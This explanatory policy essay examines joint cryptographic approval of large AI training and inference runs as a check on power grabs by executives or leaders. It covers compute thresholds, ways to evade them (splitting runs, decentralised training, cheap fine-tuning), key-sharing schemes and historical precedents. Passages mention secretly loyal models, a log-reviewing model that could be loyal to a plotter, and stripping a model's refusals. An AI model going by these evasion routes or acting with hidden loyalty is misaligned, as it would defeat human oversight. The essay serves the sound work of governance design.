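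The suppliers' independence depends on who is seeking power. A chief executive at an AI developer doesn't appoint the managers of TSMC or SK Hynix and would find it hard to overrule a foreign company's refusal. A US president has more influence over them. The Match Act would direct the administration to apply its controls to foreign equipment makers after a period of negotiation, and Taiwan and South Korea rely on the United States for their defense.

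Events at Nvidia also suggest that the White House can influence who runs a chip company. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 during a scandal over his relationship with an executive at a major customer. President Trump publicly suggested Apple's Tim Cook as a replacement, then backed Huang's return. The board reinstated Huang after 11 days, saying that senior government officials had told it he posed no national security risk. The board made the decision, but a company may hesitate to refuse chips to a president who might influence who runs it.

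Suppliers know even less than cloud providers about what their chips are used for. An issuer could demand more information before each renewal, and might one day be able to confirm some of it through attestation.

Thousands of people work at each of these companies, but very few decide whether to ship an order. A TSMC technician handling a silicon wafer can't tell which developer will use its chips, and so has no realistic chance to object. A license issuer could be even smaller, perhaps a few officials and one signing key, unless its designers divided the key among independent holders. With millions of chips to license, the issuer would have to renew most licenses automatically, so somebody would first have to decide which jobs a person should review.

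## Which training and inference runs would need approval?

A large cluster runs many jobs at once, and most of them are routine. If a panel had to approve every job, its members would soon sign without reading. A joint-approval rule therefore needs a test that picks out the few runs people must review. Laws in Europe and the United States already single out AI models by how much computing was used to train them, though these laws require reports and safety plans rather than permission. An approval rule could use the same test for training, but it would need a different one for inference, because someone plotting a power grab could run a million copies of a model for a weekend without crossing any threshold in current law.

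### Thresholds for training

A training threshold applies to the total number of operations used to train a model. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) uses the standard estimate of six operations per weight for each token of training data. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. A model with one trillion weights, trained on 17 trillion tokens, would therefore take about 10^26 operations (FLOP).

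The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission must change that figure when necessary to keep up with the technology, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. That total includes later fine-tuning (further training for a narrower purpose) and reinforcement learning, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), so a developer can't restart the count by calling the last stage a new project. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that the law also defines a separate tier of developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on the most advanced models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier*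 (2026).

Congress may replace these state laws. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, also uses 10^26. In September its sponsor hoped for a November committee hearing, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The bill's definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government", which would make it a poor model for a safeguard against a president.

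The 2023 executive order, since revoked, had a second test, which applied to computing clusters rather than models. Owners had to report any cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations a second if its connections were fast enough (Rahman 2026, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*).

A cluster of 100,000 chips, each able to do 10^15 operations a second (roughly the speed of an H100), is exactly at that threshold. Suppose a training run achieves 40% of the cluster's top speed for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. The other 60% is lost while chips wait for data and for each other.

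100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10^26 FLOP

The run would pass the EU threshold on its third day and California's on its 29th. Developers can wait until then to report a run, but they need approval before it starts, so approvers would have to rely on the developer's forecast and on a lock that stops the run if it exceeds what they approved.

### The same chips after training

Suppose the training is finished and the owner uses the 100,000 chips to run the model. Producing a token takes about two operations per weight, a third of what training on a token takes. A model that uses 100 billion weights for each token therefore needs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token. Chips often spend much of their time during inference fetching weights from memory, so assume they reach only 10% of their top speed.

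100,000 × 10^15 × 0.1 ÷ (2 × 10^11) = 5 × 10^7 tokens per second

The cluster can run a million copies of the model at once if each writes 50 tokens a second, which is far faster than a person can speak. Because the copies run around the clock, they work as many hours as 4.2 million people working 40 hours a week. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) discusses a similar estimate by Amodei, that the chips used to train a leading model could then run "millions" of copies.

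The estimate of one million copies depends on its assumptions. If the model needed ten times as much computing per token, the chips could run only 100,000 copies, while tripling the chips' efficiency would allow three million. Working with long documents also increases the computing needed per token. The estimate doesn't measure how well the copies do their work. Ord points out that if a model needs to "think" 100 times as long to do a task well, the same chips can do only 1% as many tasks.

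Even so, the calculation shows why inference needs its own trigger. Over a 48-hour weekend, the million copies would use about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, a sixth of the EU's training threshold. They would take 116 days to reach 10^26 FLOP. If legislators only added inference to the existing totals, a quick coup could be over long before they learned of it. A better measure would be how many copies one person or office can direct at a time.

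No major threshold counts inference. Ansari found no mention of it in the EU's AI Act, the revoked US order or Britain's emerging voluntary code.

### Five possible triggers

The table compares five triggers, with invented figures to make each one concrete.

| Trigger | Example | What it misses | Ordinary business it would catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total training operations | Any model above 10^26 FLOP | Running or slightly changing an existing model | Probably dozens of models a year by 2028 |
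| Share of a cluster | One project using over 10% of the chips | A small share of an enormous cluster | Every flagship training run and popular product |
| Sustained inference by one user | Over 10,000 copies for more than a day | Short bursts, and use split among accounts | Big business customers and AI research agents |
| Change of purpose | Chips approved for customers start working for the chief executive | False or vague descriptions | Routine switches between training, testing and serving |
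| Access to a model without safeguards | Anyone running such a model outside an approved test | A secretly loyal model that otherwise behaves normally | Safety and security testing |

A threshold on total training compute is the easiest to administer. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gave a median forecast of a cumulative total of 81 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 165 above 10^25. A panel could properly review 81 models.

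Setting the approval threshold as a share of the cluster is useful inside one company but works badly as a law. On a cluster of a million chips, a project could use 9% without approval, which is 90,000 chips and nearly enough to run the million copies. A threshold set as a fixed number of chips would avoid this.

A limit on inference by one user matches the coup scenario most closely, but it would also disrupt more legitimate work than the other options. Anthropic's busiest internal platform already has about 30,000 agents, three times the limit in the table. Users are also hard to identify. A company that resells a model to a million customers can look like one very large user, and an official with 500 accounts can look like 500 small ones. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) adds that several parties can run parts of the same task without knowing about each other, and that one agent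 can store results for another to pick up later. Approvers could reduce the burden by giving standing permission for a described service, such as answering the public's questions, and reviewing it again only if the people giving the instructions change.

A change in a model's purpose would trigger such a review, and Congress is considering a similar trigger. The U.S. House of Representatives bill defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, if the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Its examples include releasing the model's weights and adding a new feature. Companies add features constantly, so the number of changes that qualify depends heavily on the meaning of "significant", and the bill leaves officials to write the criteria.

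Models without safeguards are worrying even when they use much less computing, so running one should require approval regardless of the run's size. Few people need such a model, and they are mostly testers who want to see what it can do when it doesn't refuse. Asking each of them for a second signature would add little work.

Lawmakers can also narrow a rule by company size. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a framework that covers developers of very large models only if they earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. This spares small firms, but a plotter could place a project in a new company with no revenue. The House bill would make this harder by counting affiliated companies together.

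A workable rule would probably combine a threshold for total training compute with a limit on how many copies of a model one person or office can direct, and would treat models without safeguards separately. Each part leaves gaps, and people have thought of many ways to exploit them.

### Splitting a run into smaller ones

Seferis and Fist use the term "compute structuring" for splitting work to stay under a threshold. A developer might spread a run over several accounts at once, train in stages and move the partly trained weights to a new account for each stage, or disguise training as another workload, such as weather simulation.

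Seferis and Fist propose a way for cloud providers to catch this. If the legal threshold were 10^26, a provider would flag any job above 10^24 that might be training. It would then add up each customer's flagged jobs, including jobs running side by side that exchange a lot of data. Disguising a job with fake activity doesn't help much, because that can only add to the computing the job uses.

Seferis and Fist also want a limit on computing speed, low enough that anyone staying under it would need at least three years to train a leading model. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, that limit is about 2,600 chips running constantly at 40% of their top speed. Many ordinary companies rent that many, so passing the limit should prompt questions rather than a full vote.

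The design was tested by reasoning through possible evasions, not by running it on a cloud provider's records. It assumes that fewer than ten providers can host such runs and that they will share information. A developer that owns its data centers would need someone outside the company to check its records.

### Training across many sites

Companies already spread single training runs over more than one data center. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, give GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 as examples and suggest that limits on electricity at one site may be the reason. An approval rule can cover these runs if it requires approval for the whole run rather than for each data center.

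A harder case is a run spread across many small clusters connected over the internet, each too small for anyone to notice. By spring 2026, a model called Covenant-72B had raised the record for this method from about 10 billion weights to 72 billion. Its training used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about one two-hundredth of California's threshold.

Rahman built a simulator to estimate how much further the method could go. He found that a determined developer could pass every existing or proposed threshold using only clusters too small to need registration under any proposal. The hardware would cost about $31 million for 10^25 FLOP and $3.8 billion for 10^26. Much of the larger sum would be wasted, because the model would be only about as good as one from a well-planned 2 × 10^25 FLOP run at a single site.

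These figures extrapolate far beyond the evidence. The simulator's main efficiency estimates come from experiments on models with at most 16 billion weights, trained in no more than 16 places at once, and Rahman acknowledges substantial uncertainty above 10^26. But the method is improving. Ansari warns that if it keeps scaling, regulators could become less able to find large training runs by looking for large buildings within a decade.

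Rahman's best reply is that an operation at hundreds of sites needs workers to buy, install and repair the machines at each one, and any of those workers might report it. Anyone who evades the threshold this way becomes more dependent on other people, which is much of what the threshold was meant to achieve. A chief executive or president who already controls a large cluster has little reason to do this.

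Inference is easier to spread across sites than training, since separate copies of a model don't have to exchange updates. A hundred sites with 1,000 chips each could run the million copies about as well as one big site. A limit on inference therefore has to apply to whoever is giving the instructions, across all the sites they use.

### Cheaper training and the value of a lead

Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing needed for a given level of performance has been halving every eight months. If this continues, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 10^25 in a little over two years and about 1.6 × 10^24 after four.

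A fixed threshold therefore stops covering some models as capable as those it once covered, while more and more models exceed it as developers spend more. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models could soon exceed the EU's threshold and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. The House bill would let officials raise its threshold but never lower it, so they could cover fewer models but couldn't extend coverage to dangerous ones that became cheap to train.

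Falling costs would matter less if a would-be usurper needed a lead over everyone else. The best model of 2028 would give its holder an enormous advantage that year, but by 2031 the army, the courts' security staff and rival companies might all have better ones. Seferis and Fist use a similar argument when they treat a detection system as "effectively safe" if it forces an evader to take three years or more. On this view the threshold should move with the leading models, perhaps set at a tenth of the largest known training run, although developers don't always disclose the size of their runs.

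This argument has limits. A lead depends on what AI other people can use, and better algorithms don't help a public that has no chips. Some abilities, such as reliably running a loyal police force, would be enough for a power grab even if someone else had a smarter system. A developer that kept a threefold improvement in its algorithms secret could also train a model below the threshold that matched its rivals' models above it.

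A slowdown in AI would weaken the argument further. A very long training run is normally a mistake, because a competitor who starts later with better chips and methods will overtake it. Rahman estimates that the longest worthwhile run is about four and a half months at recent rates of progress. It would be about two years under a treaty that sharply slowed the field, so an evader could train for longer on fewer chips and still produce a model close to the most advanced.

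### Models that already exist

A plotter may not need a large training run. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) lists four ways to make a model more capable without much new training. A developer can fine-tune the model, expand it, give it more computing during inference, or reuse an existing model, for instance by training a smaller one on its answers. Ord calculates that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might perform like one trained with 10^27 if it used 10,000 times as much inference. He adds that many methods stop helping well before that point, though in 2025 laboratories were quickly raising that limit.

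Changing whom a model serves could take very little computing. Fine-tuning the example model on a billion tokens would need 6 × 10^20 FLOP, which 100 chips could finish in about four hours. Nobody has shown publicly how much retraining it would take to give a model a dependable hidden loyalty. Removing a model's refusals is known to take little computing, and Seferis and Fist say their method can't handle this case.

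California's way of counting would cover the four-hour job, because the fine-tuning adds to a total that is already above 10^26. But an approval rule that copied it would send every small adjustment of a large model to the panel. It would be more practical to control who can retrain the weights and to require approval before the changed model runs on a large number of chips.

Large-scale inference is therefore the last good place for a check. Ord points out that someone who steals a model still has to pay to run it. In the example, each chip supports ten copies, so a thief with 100 chips could run 1,000 copies. That many could do serious damage in a cyberattack but would be far too few to act as an army.

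### Finding undeclared runs

Rules like these can be enforced only on runs that somebody knows about. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide the search for hidden runs into two tasks. Inspectors have to account for everything that known data centers do, and find any undeclared data centers or scattered collections of chips.

The first job resembles an audit. Suppose the owner of the 100,000 chips declares work that would keep 60,000 of them busy, but power meters suggest that 90,000 are running. The unexplained 30,000 could support 300,000 copies of the model. Baker and colleagues describe several sources of evidence for this check, including security features in the chips, devices that record traffic between them and sensors that measure power use. All of these need more research before they could withstand a determined cheat. Whistleblower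 programs and staff interviews could start with much less preparation, but their success depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are.

Finding undeclared sites depends more on tracking chips. Rahman rates a chip registry with location checks as highly effective against companies and moderately effective against states. He rates whistleblowers high against companies but low against states, where employees may have nobody safe to tell. He rates monitoring internet traffic as nearly useless, because the messages are encrypted and easy to disguise. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) recommends that owners also register clusters with a lot of memory, which are the most useful for training spread across sites. MIRI said in April that this would nearly double an evader's costs. In May, Rahman, who works at MIRI, put the increase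 at about 50% for a run of 10^25 FLOP.

Most of this work assumes an opponent who acts slowly. Baker and colleagues concentrate on the use of thousands of chips for several months, which gives inspectors time to compare records. But a leader with a trained model could switch chips from serving customers to working for him within an hour. Even an accurate audit the following month would come too late to stop him, so inference runs have to be checked before they start.

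## How would joint approval work, and who would hold the keys?

Sastry and colleagues propose that AI chips, or the software controlling them, should process a very large job only after every required party has signed it with a cryptographic key, so any one of them could block it. The requirement would cover training runs and the riskiest inference jobs. They call the proposal speculative, say it may be justified only in extreme scenarios, and offer it as a direction for research. Two years later, Ansari gave the idea his lowest feasibility rating.

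Requiring several digital signatures is routine in other fields. Companies that store cryptocurrency, for example, often require several employees to sign before moving a large sum. The harder part for AI will probably be finding independent approvers who know what they are signing.

### From request to renewal

Suppose a developer wants to train a model on 100,000 chips for 90 days, using about 3 × 10^26 operations, and needs five of seven approvers to agree. Published designs suggest a process like this:

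1. The developer files a request naming the model, the chips, the dates, the maximum number of operations and the people who will control the finished model. Software computes a digital fingerprint of the request, so that any later change makes the signatures useless.
2. The developer presents its evidence, such as the training plan, test results from earlier models and a list of everyone who can change the code. Approvers question the staff and consult outside evaluators.
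3. Each approver who agrees signs the fingerprint with a private key stored on a secure device. An approver who objects, or hasn't decided, doesn't sign.
4. The cluster's scheduler, or each chip, checks the signatures against a stored list of the seven approvers. In a method that Petrie and Aarne wrote for approving changes to a chip's software, the processor ignores strangers, counts nobody twice and accepts the file once it has enough valid signatures. The same method would work for a job.
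5. The chips start work and count their operations against the approved maximum.
6. Before the approval expires, the developer reports what the run has done so far and asks for a renewal. If too few approvers sign, the job saves its progress and stops.
7. In an emergency, the approvers refuse to renew, or someone at the site cuts the power.

A scheduler could do the check in step 4 on today's chips, but an administrator at the data center could switch the check off. A check inside the chip would be much harder to remove, but it needs on-chip licenses, which nobody has built yet.

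*Resourced Authority A Mechanism-Design Model for Participatory Governance of Deployed AI Agents* (2026) describes a license that would suit steps 5 and 6. The license specifies a model, a computing budget and a time window. People can take their time deciding whether to sign it, and the hardware then enforces the budget by itself, so a job never has to pause for approval. The paper has people judge whether an AI system has done harm, because hardware can't determine that.

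### Splitting one key among several people

The method in step 4 gives each approver a separate key and counts the signatures. A threshold signature instead splits a single key into pieces, so that any five of the seven holders can together produce one ordinary signature, but four can't.

For example, designers could split the secret number 12 among three people so that any two can recover it. They would draw the line y = 12 + 5x and give the three people its heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 17, 22 and 27. Any two people can draw the line through their points and see that it crosses the vertical axis at 12. One person alone learns nothing about the secret, because a line through a single point could cross the axis anywhere. To require five of seven people, the designers would use a curve that takes five points to determine.

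With a threshold signature, each holder uses their own piece of the key to calculate part of the signature, and software combines the parts. The complete key never has to exist in one place, as long as the holders created it jointly. An official who made the key alone and handed out the pieces could keep a copy.

Threshold signatures are convenient for chip makers because each chip stores only one public key, and the key holders can replace a colleague without changing anything on the chips. But an ordinary threshold signature doesn't show which five people took part, and a safeguard against power grabs should make it easy to find out who approved what. Separate signatures identify the approvers and add little data, since seven of them would typically take up less than half a kilobyte.

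Approvals could still be secret. Petrie and Aarne note that a signature proves an approver signed something, but proving that an approver did *not* sign something would probably require evidence from every device that holds the approver's key. Five corrupt approvers could therefore sign a license without the other two knowing. To address this, chips could reject any approval without a receipt from a public log. Some web browsers already use a similar rule for the certificates that prove a website's identity.

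### How many signatures are enough?

Suppose a plotter has a 20% chance of capturing each approver, through bribery, threats or persuasion, and that success with one doesn't affect his chances with the others. He needs at least five of the seven. There are 21 ways to choose five people from seven and seven ways to choose six, so his chance of getting a wrongful approval is:

21 × 0.2^5 × 0.8^2 + 7 × 0.2^6 × 0.8 + 0.2^7 ≈ 0.0047, or about 0.5%

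A plotter who had to capture only one approver would succeed 20% of the time.

Honest approvers also get sick or go on vacation. If each is unavailable 10% of the time, at least three will be missing about 2.6% of the time, and legitimate runs will have to wait when that happens.

These calculations treat the approvers as independent, which they won't be if one person appoints all of them. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that this person is part of the plot and fills every seat with loyalists. The table compares different quorums.

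| Signatures needed | Wrongful approval, independent approvers | Wrongful approval, one appointer | Legitimate run blocked by absences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 3.3% | 13.0% | 0.3% |
| 5 of 7 | 0.5% | 10.4% | 2.6% |
| 6 of 7 | 0.04% | 10.0% | 15% |
| 7 of 7 | 0.001% | 10.0% | 52% |

If one person appoints all seven approvers, raising the quorum from five to seven barely reduces the chance of wrongful approval, but it blocks half of all legitimate runs. Dividing the appointments works better. If three people appoint three, two and two approvers, and each appointer has an independent 10% chance of joining the plot, the chance of wrongful approval with a quorum of five falls to about 5%. With seven appointers choosing one approver each, it falls to about 2%.

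Shared information creates the same problem as a shared appointer. If all seven approvers rely on one test report, a plotter can deceive them all by falsifying it. At least some approvers need their own evaluators and their own contacts among the developer's staff.

The percentages are invented, so they can't predict how often joint approval would fail, but they are useful for comparing designs. The comparison suggests that designers should worry more about who appoints the approvers than about adding an eighth or ninth signature.

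Joint approval can also prevent honest mistakes. Suppose seven companies could each start a dangerous project, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 52%, but if five of the seven had to agree, the chance of approval would be about 0.02%. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call the risk of one mistaken actor going ahead alone the "unilateralist's curse". Sastry and colleagues cite their work to explain how joint control could stop lone actors from imposing huge risks on everyone else.

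Requiring unanimity makes it easy to block safe projects by mistake. If each of seven approvers independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a safe project dangerous, there is a 52% chance that at least one will veto it. If only five of the seven must approve, the chance of blocking the project falls to 2.6%.

### Agreeing to start and agreeing to continue

A developer could honestly get approval to train a medical research model, then change the training data a week later. If the run needed the approvers' consent only to start, they could complain about the change but couldn't stop the run.

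Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, conclude that the only reliable way to switch off someone else's chips remotely is to let the chips' permission to run expire. The owner could block a stop command, but can't keep the chips running by cutting the network connection, because a chip that receives no new permission will eventually stop.

Each renewal is another chance for absent approvers to stop a run by accident. With weekly licenses, a 90-day run needs 13 approvals, counting the first. If each has a 2.6% chance of failing for lack of a quorum, the run has a 29% chance of at least one interruption. Requiring five signatures to start but only four for each renewal would reduce that chance to about 6%.

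*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* recommends a similar arrangement for updating the rules built into chips. All the approvers, probably major countries or groups of countries, would have to sign any new set of rules, but a majority could extend the existing rules if talks broke down. Without that fallback, any one country could shut down the world's AI chips by refusing to sign.

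The same work points out that easier renewals could let a few approvers secretly extend the old, looser rules for their own data centers after everyone agrees to stricter ones. A possible remedy is to keep each approver's key inside a device that numbers every signature and will not sign two conflicting approvals.

For inference, weekly renewals would be too slow to stop a weekend coup. The approvers can't meet every hour, but each could have a computer that automatically signed an hourly renewal for an approved service until the approver switched it off. If renewal took five signatures, any three approvers could stop the service within an hour. The disadvantage is that an approver who did nothing would again count as consenting, so approvers should also have to confirm each week that they still agree.

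### Who should hold the keys?

Sastry and colleagues suggest government regulators, independent auditors or an international body as approvers. Other possible approvers are legislators, judges, the developer's staff and allied governments. The table gives rough judgments of each, mainly with the United States in mind.

| Approver | Independent of a chief executive? | Independent of a president? | Technical knowledge | Likely speed |
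|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Mostly | Little | Medium to high | Days to weeks |
| Outside auditor | Little, if the company pays | Partly | High | Days |
| Legislators from several parties | Mostly | Opposition members, yes | Low | Days to weeks |
| Judge | Yes | Mostly | Low | Hours to weeks |
| Representative elected by staff | Little | Partly | High | Hours |
| Allied government | Yes | Mostly | Medium | Weeks |

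None of these is good at everything, which is a reason to mix them. A panel could have one member from each row, plus a second legislator so that the governing party and the opposition both have a seat. A president might control the regulator and his own party's legislator. If he was working with the chief executive, he might also get the auditor and the staff representative, for a total of four signatures. He would still need the judge, the opposition legislator or the ally. If all seven members were regulators, he might be able to replace everyone who refused.

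Judges are independent, but they may approve nearly everything if they hear only one side. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviews secret government requests to wiretap suspected spies and terrorists, usually without anyone arguing against them. From 1979 to 2012 it rejected 11 of more than 33,900 applications. That count understates the court's scrutiny, because judges often make the government change a request before they approve it. Its presiding judge reported that this happened to about a quarter of applications during three months of 2013. A panel reviewing AI runs could appoint someone to argue against each one.

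Legislators from opposing parties would be among the hardest keyholders for a president to capture together. Congress already trusts small bipartisan groups with secrets. For the most sensitive covert operations, the president can limit the briefing to eight congressional leaders from both parties, but they have no veto. A law that let two legislators block AI runs on the government's own computers might be unconstitutional, for a reason similar to the one in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). In that case, the US Supreme Court struck down a law that let one house of Congress overrule an executive decision without passing new legislation.

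A staff representative could know things that no outsider does, such as which team has suddenly stopped talking to colleagues. The representative would need a fixed term and protection from dismissal.

A domestic leader would find an allied government harder to replace than any other approver, but the leader's country would probably also be least willing to accept one. Still, the United States has shared control of something just as sensitive.

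### Nuclear keys and internet keys

From 1959 to 1963, Britain hosted 60 American Thor nuclear missiles under a "dual key" system. A British officer's key was needed to launch a missile and an American officer's key to arm its warhead, so neither country could use the weapons alone.

Sastry and colleagues cite a different nuclear precedent, the permissive action link, a coded lock that keeps a weapon disabled until someone enters the right code. President Kennedy ordered these locks for US weapons in Europe in 1962, partly because of worries that someone might seize or use the weapons without permission. The troops guarding a weapon receive the code only with a valid order. An AI data center could work the same way, with outsiders holding the keys to the operator's chips.

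The US military's two-person rule for work on nuclear weapons requires two authorized people to be present, and each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. By this standard, an approver who doesn't understand a training run shouldn't count toward the quorum.

Launching a Minuteman missile normally takes four people. A squadron has 50 missiles and five underground control centers, each with a crew of two. Both members of a crew have to turn their keys together, and a second crew has to do the same. Any other crew can delay the launch. If only one crew sends the command and no other crew objects, the missiles still launch after a delay. This makes a launch possible even if an attack has destroyed the other centers. A panel for AI runs could use a similar delay when some approvers are unreachable, letting a run start with four signatures after two weeks if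 nobody has objected.

None of this restrains a US president, who can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's agreement. The crews check that an order is authentic, not that it is wise or legal. The rules were designed to stop a rogue officer, while multi-party control of AI would also have to stop the leader.

People may also defeat a lock because it slows them down. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, said that until 1977 the Air Force kept the missiles' unlocking code at eight zeros because commanders feared delays in a war. The Air Force has denied ever using that code. Developers in a hurry would have the same motive to leave a valid approval permanently in place.

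The internet's Domain Name System is a more open example. It translates names such as example.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. A cryptographic key for the top level of the system, called the root zone, lets computers check that the system's answers are genuine. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names, has held a ceremony about four times a year since 2010 to use this key.

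The ceremonies alternate between secure sites in Virginia and California. Each site has seven volunteers from the internet community, at least three of whom must attend. Each volunteer brings a metal key that opens a safe-deposit box containing a smart card in a tamper-evident bag. The cards unlock the device that holds the signing key. A representative of Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone, reads out the fingerprint of the file to be signed, and everyone checks that it matches. The device then produces about three months of signatures. Staff follow a published script, and ICANN streams the event online. Seven other volunteers hold cards that can recover a backup of the key if five of them take part.

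The ceremony has continued despite disruptions. In February 2020 the lock on a safe broke, and ICANN postponed the ceremony for several days while a locksmith drilled the safe open. Two months later the pandemic kept volunteers at home, so some sent their metal keys to ICANN's staff and watched remotely. The staff produced nine months of signatures at once so that they wouldn't need another ceremony soon.

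Keeping the internet running was more important than following the normal procedure, and the volunteers agreed to the change. But the episode shows that an organization with the equipment in its own building can carry on without the key holders. The locksmith could have opened the deposit boxes too. The ceremony is secure largely because people all over the world would notice tampering and have time to respond. That might not deter a leader who is seizing power over a weekend.

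The volunteers also have a much easier job than people approving AI runs would. They check that a file is authentic and that everyone followed the script, but don't have to judge whether signing it is a good idea. ICANN chooses all of them, which matters little for a technical task but would be a serious flaw in a check on political power.

### When approvers abuse the veto

Sastry and colleagues observe that joint control can be seen as spreading power out, but also as giving enormous power to everyone with a veto. They warn that well-intentioned rules of this kind have blocked useful projects, including some that would have served the rules' purpose. A panel member could hold up a medical model to win an unrelated political concession, or delay one company as a favor to another.

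In an extreme example, any single member of Poland's parliament in the 17th and 18th centuries could end a session and cancel everything it had passed. Foreign powers bribed members to do this, which was much cheaper than buying a majority. About a third of the sessions between 1573 and 1763 passed no laws.

Requiring five of seven members to agree would prevent this kind of sabotage by one person, but any three members could still block a run together. They would have less bargaining power if they had to give written reasons by a deadline and a court could review a refusal. However, a leader who controlled the court could use it to overturn legitimate refusals.

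A country could even use its veto against the others. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a country that secretly finds a way around the locks on its own chips. It could then refuse to renew everyone else's licenses, turning a small advantage into a huge one. Letting a majority extend the licenses would prevent this, unless the country had enough allies on the panel.

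If every approver must agree before a run can start, the most cautious one decides, and a domestic panel with this rule could stop nearly everything. Unanimity has the opposite effect when it applies to new restrictions, because the most risk-tolerant approver can then block them. A treaty with that rule could leave dangerous runs unrestricted for years.

The best reply to the worry about lost progress is a narrow scope. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-center AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips produced in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips. Work on laptops, phones and most business computers would never need approval. Among AI chips, the rule could cover only the few dozen largest training runs and the largest uses of a model by one office.

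*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) suggests a further protection, which is that a chip whose permission expired could always return to a permanent minimum set of rules, such as a limit on how many chips can work together. Small users could then keep working whatever the approvers decided. The later work compares such a minimum to a bill of rights. If someone found a loophole in it, though, engineers couldn't force users to install a fix.

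It also suggests giving every major party a veto over research chips while exempting chips that run finished models. The exemption would reduce the economic damage, and it makes sense if the danger is an uncontrollable new model. But the veto would do little against a power grab, because a loyal AI workforce would run on the exempt chips.

### What approvers would see

Approvers need to know a lot about a run, and a developer has good reasons to tell them as little as possible. Sastry and colleagues note that some details are secret even from most of the developer's own employees. If each of seven approvers had a 2% chance of leaking something important in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be 13%.

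Not every approver needs the model's weights or the full training recipe. Approvers could read sensitive documents in a secure room at the developer's office. The chips could also keep records, like an airplane's flight recorder. Petrie and Aarne suggest saving fingerprints of the chips' memory at random moments. After an incident, the developer would have to hand over the full memory contents from those moments, which must match the fingerprints, and the code and data needed to explain how the run got from one snapshot to the next. Regulators could also receive the logs after a delay, when competitors would have less use for them.

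Detailed logs would be far too long for people to read. Petrie and Aarne estimate that 100,000 chips could generate a gigabyte of logs every second, or about 8 million gigabytes during a 90-day run. They suggest that a language model could review the logs inside the data center, so that the developer's secrets never leave. But the reviewer model could be secretly loyal too, so the developer shouldn't supply it.

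Even a large log can leave out the most important fact, which is who benefits from a computation. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues concede in their 2025 overview that their hardware couldn't verify this. They think it may eventually be possible to check that a developer trained a model to follow a particular published set of principles, but say this would be difficult today, partly because models may not have precisely defined goals.

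Legislators and judges would struggle to evaluate a training method, but they could ask who can give the model instructions, who can retrain it, and whether anyone outside the leader's circle can see how he uses it. A chief executive who wants 40,000 chips for a private project should find these questions awkward. He could lie, but he would have to lie to seven offices, and some of them can question his staff.

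Sastry and colleagues suggest that zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else, might one day help preserve secrecy. A developer might prove that a training run stayed within its budget, or that a model passed a particular test, while keeping the model and its data private.

These proofs are far from practical for the largest runs. According to Ansari, the researcher Yonadav Shavit found them computationally inefficient at this scale. Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues reported in 2024 that their system took 15 minutes to prove a single training step for an image-recognition model with 10 million weights. That was much better than earlier methods, but a trillion-weight model is 100,000 times bigger and takes many steps to train. Newer methods may be faster, but they would need to be several orders of magnitude faster to be practical.

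Shavit proposes instead that the developer and the inspectors agree on a neutral cluster that both trust. The developer saves copies of the model during training, and the inspectors rerun selected parts of the training on the neutral cluster to check that the results match. This needs much less computation than a zero-knowledge proof of the whole run, but Shavit says researchers still have to make such checks secure and efficient. The cluster would need guards and administrators whom neither side controls.

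Approvers could get some simpler assurances sooner. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues report a working prototype, built on existing confidential computing, in which an evaluator tests a model without seeing its weights and the developer never sees the test questions. Keeping the questions secret makes it harder to train a model to pass, but someone still has to write a test that can detect a hidden loyalty.

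## Does joint approval fit national projects built for speed?

Governments that want more AI computing have mostly tried to speed up construction, for example by cutting the permits a data center needs. A country could do this and still require five people to sign off before anyone trained a large model there. The United States has chosen speed for both construction and training, and its government makes much the same argument against building permits as against approval of AI models.

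### Permits for buildings

President Trump's July 2025 order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), covers data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI. It requires agencies to shorten environmental reviews, offer federal land and arrange financial help for large projects. It also allows the military to lease out land on its bases. White & Case's *Trump administration issues executive order to streamline data center development* (2025) quotes the administration's complaint that existing rules "make it almost impossible to build" this infrastructure.

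The order was meant to speed up construction and doesn't mention who may start a training run. But it revoked a January 2025 order by President Biden that tied building on federal sites to national-security evaluations of the models developed there. This removed a possible check on how developers use those sites.

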